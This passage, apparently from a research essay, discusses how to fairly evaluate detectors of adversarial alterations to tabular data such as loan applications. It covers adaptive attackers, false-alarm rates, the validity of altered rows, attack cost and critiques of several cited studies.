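The same distinction applies to the "near-perfect" claim by Kapri and colleagues, which is quite believable for the attacks they tried. If it covered every permitted alteration, it would probably imply a breakthrough in robust classification, which they do not claim, so the narrower reading is the sensible one.

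The converse of the theorem also holds. A classifier that withstands changes up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that withstands changes up to $\epsilon$ by rejecting any row that has a differently classified row within $\epsilon/2$. If computing time is ignored, the option to reject can therefore double the size of the changes a defender can withstand. But this detector rejects every honest row near the decision boundary, so the harm would again fall on borderline applicants.

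### A fair test

A test of the comparison should start with attackers who know all the models and the threshold. The detection rate on a fixed set of altered rows is a poor measure against these attackers, because they would not submit rows that raise an alarm. A better measure is the share of original rows for which the attacker finds a permitted alteration that fools the model without raising an alarm. Suppose attackers can get 900 of 1,000 bad loan applications approved without the detector and 700 with it. The detector stops 200 applications, even if it catches 99% of the rows built by attackers who ignore it.

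The altered rows must also be valid. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* criticises earlier tests for scoring invalid rows as successful attacks and introduces a tool, AURORA, that gives implausible rows less weight. A row counts fully up to a certain distance from the original and only a tenth as much at twice that distance. But AURORA penalises invalid categories only beyond the first distance, so a nearby row with an impossible category could still count in full. Discarding invalid rows seems simpler for testing a detector.

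*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) presents a stronger gradient attack designed for the constraints of tables. "Adaptive" here means that the attack adjusts itself during its search, so a detector that withstands it has not necessarily been tested against an attacker who knows about the comparison.

Researchers should report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Carlini and Wagner suggest 1% as a minimum standard. Where attacks are rare, defenders should also report the result at 0.1%. Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to test on more than one dataset and to release their code, which was missing for seven of the ten detectors they examined.

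The last requirement is the effort and expense of the attack, such as the number of changed features, the number of queries and the price of any real-world change. *TabularBench* similarly calls for realistic attacker capabilities and a reasonable computing budget. A detector that doesn't completely stop any attack could still be worth having if it forces the attacker to make six false statements on a loan application instead of two, because the lender can check each one.

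The results should also report the drawbacks of the defense itself, as *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* (2023) does for fraud detection. Its method, which trains the model to withstand altered data, prevents performance drops of about 30% under moderate attacks but lowers performance by less than 7% when there is no attack.

No published cross-model result appears to meet all these requirements. Feldsar and colleagues come closest, but they compared predictions on images, and their attacker had only limited knowledge. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit attacked each of their vision models separately. *Adversarial Attacks Detection Method for Tabular Data* tests attacks on the classifiers rather than on the detector, which judges whole batches of rows. Kapri and colleagues do compare rationales on tables, but their abstract does not cover adaptive attackers, false alarms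 or the validity of the altered rows.
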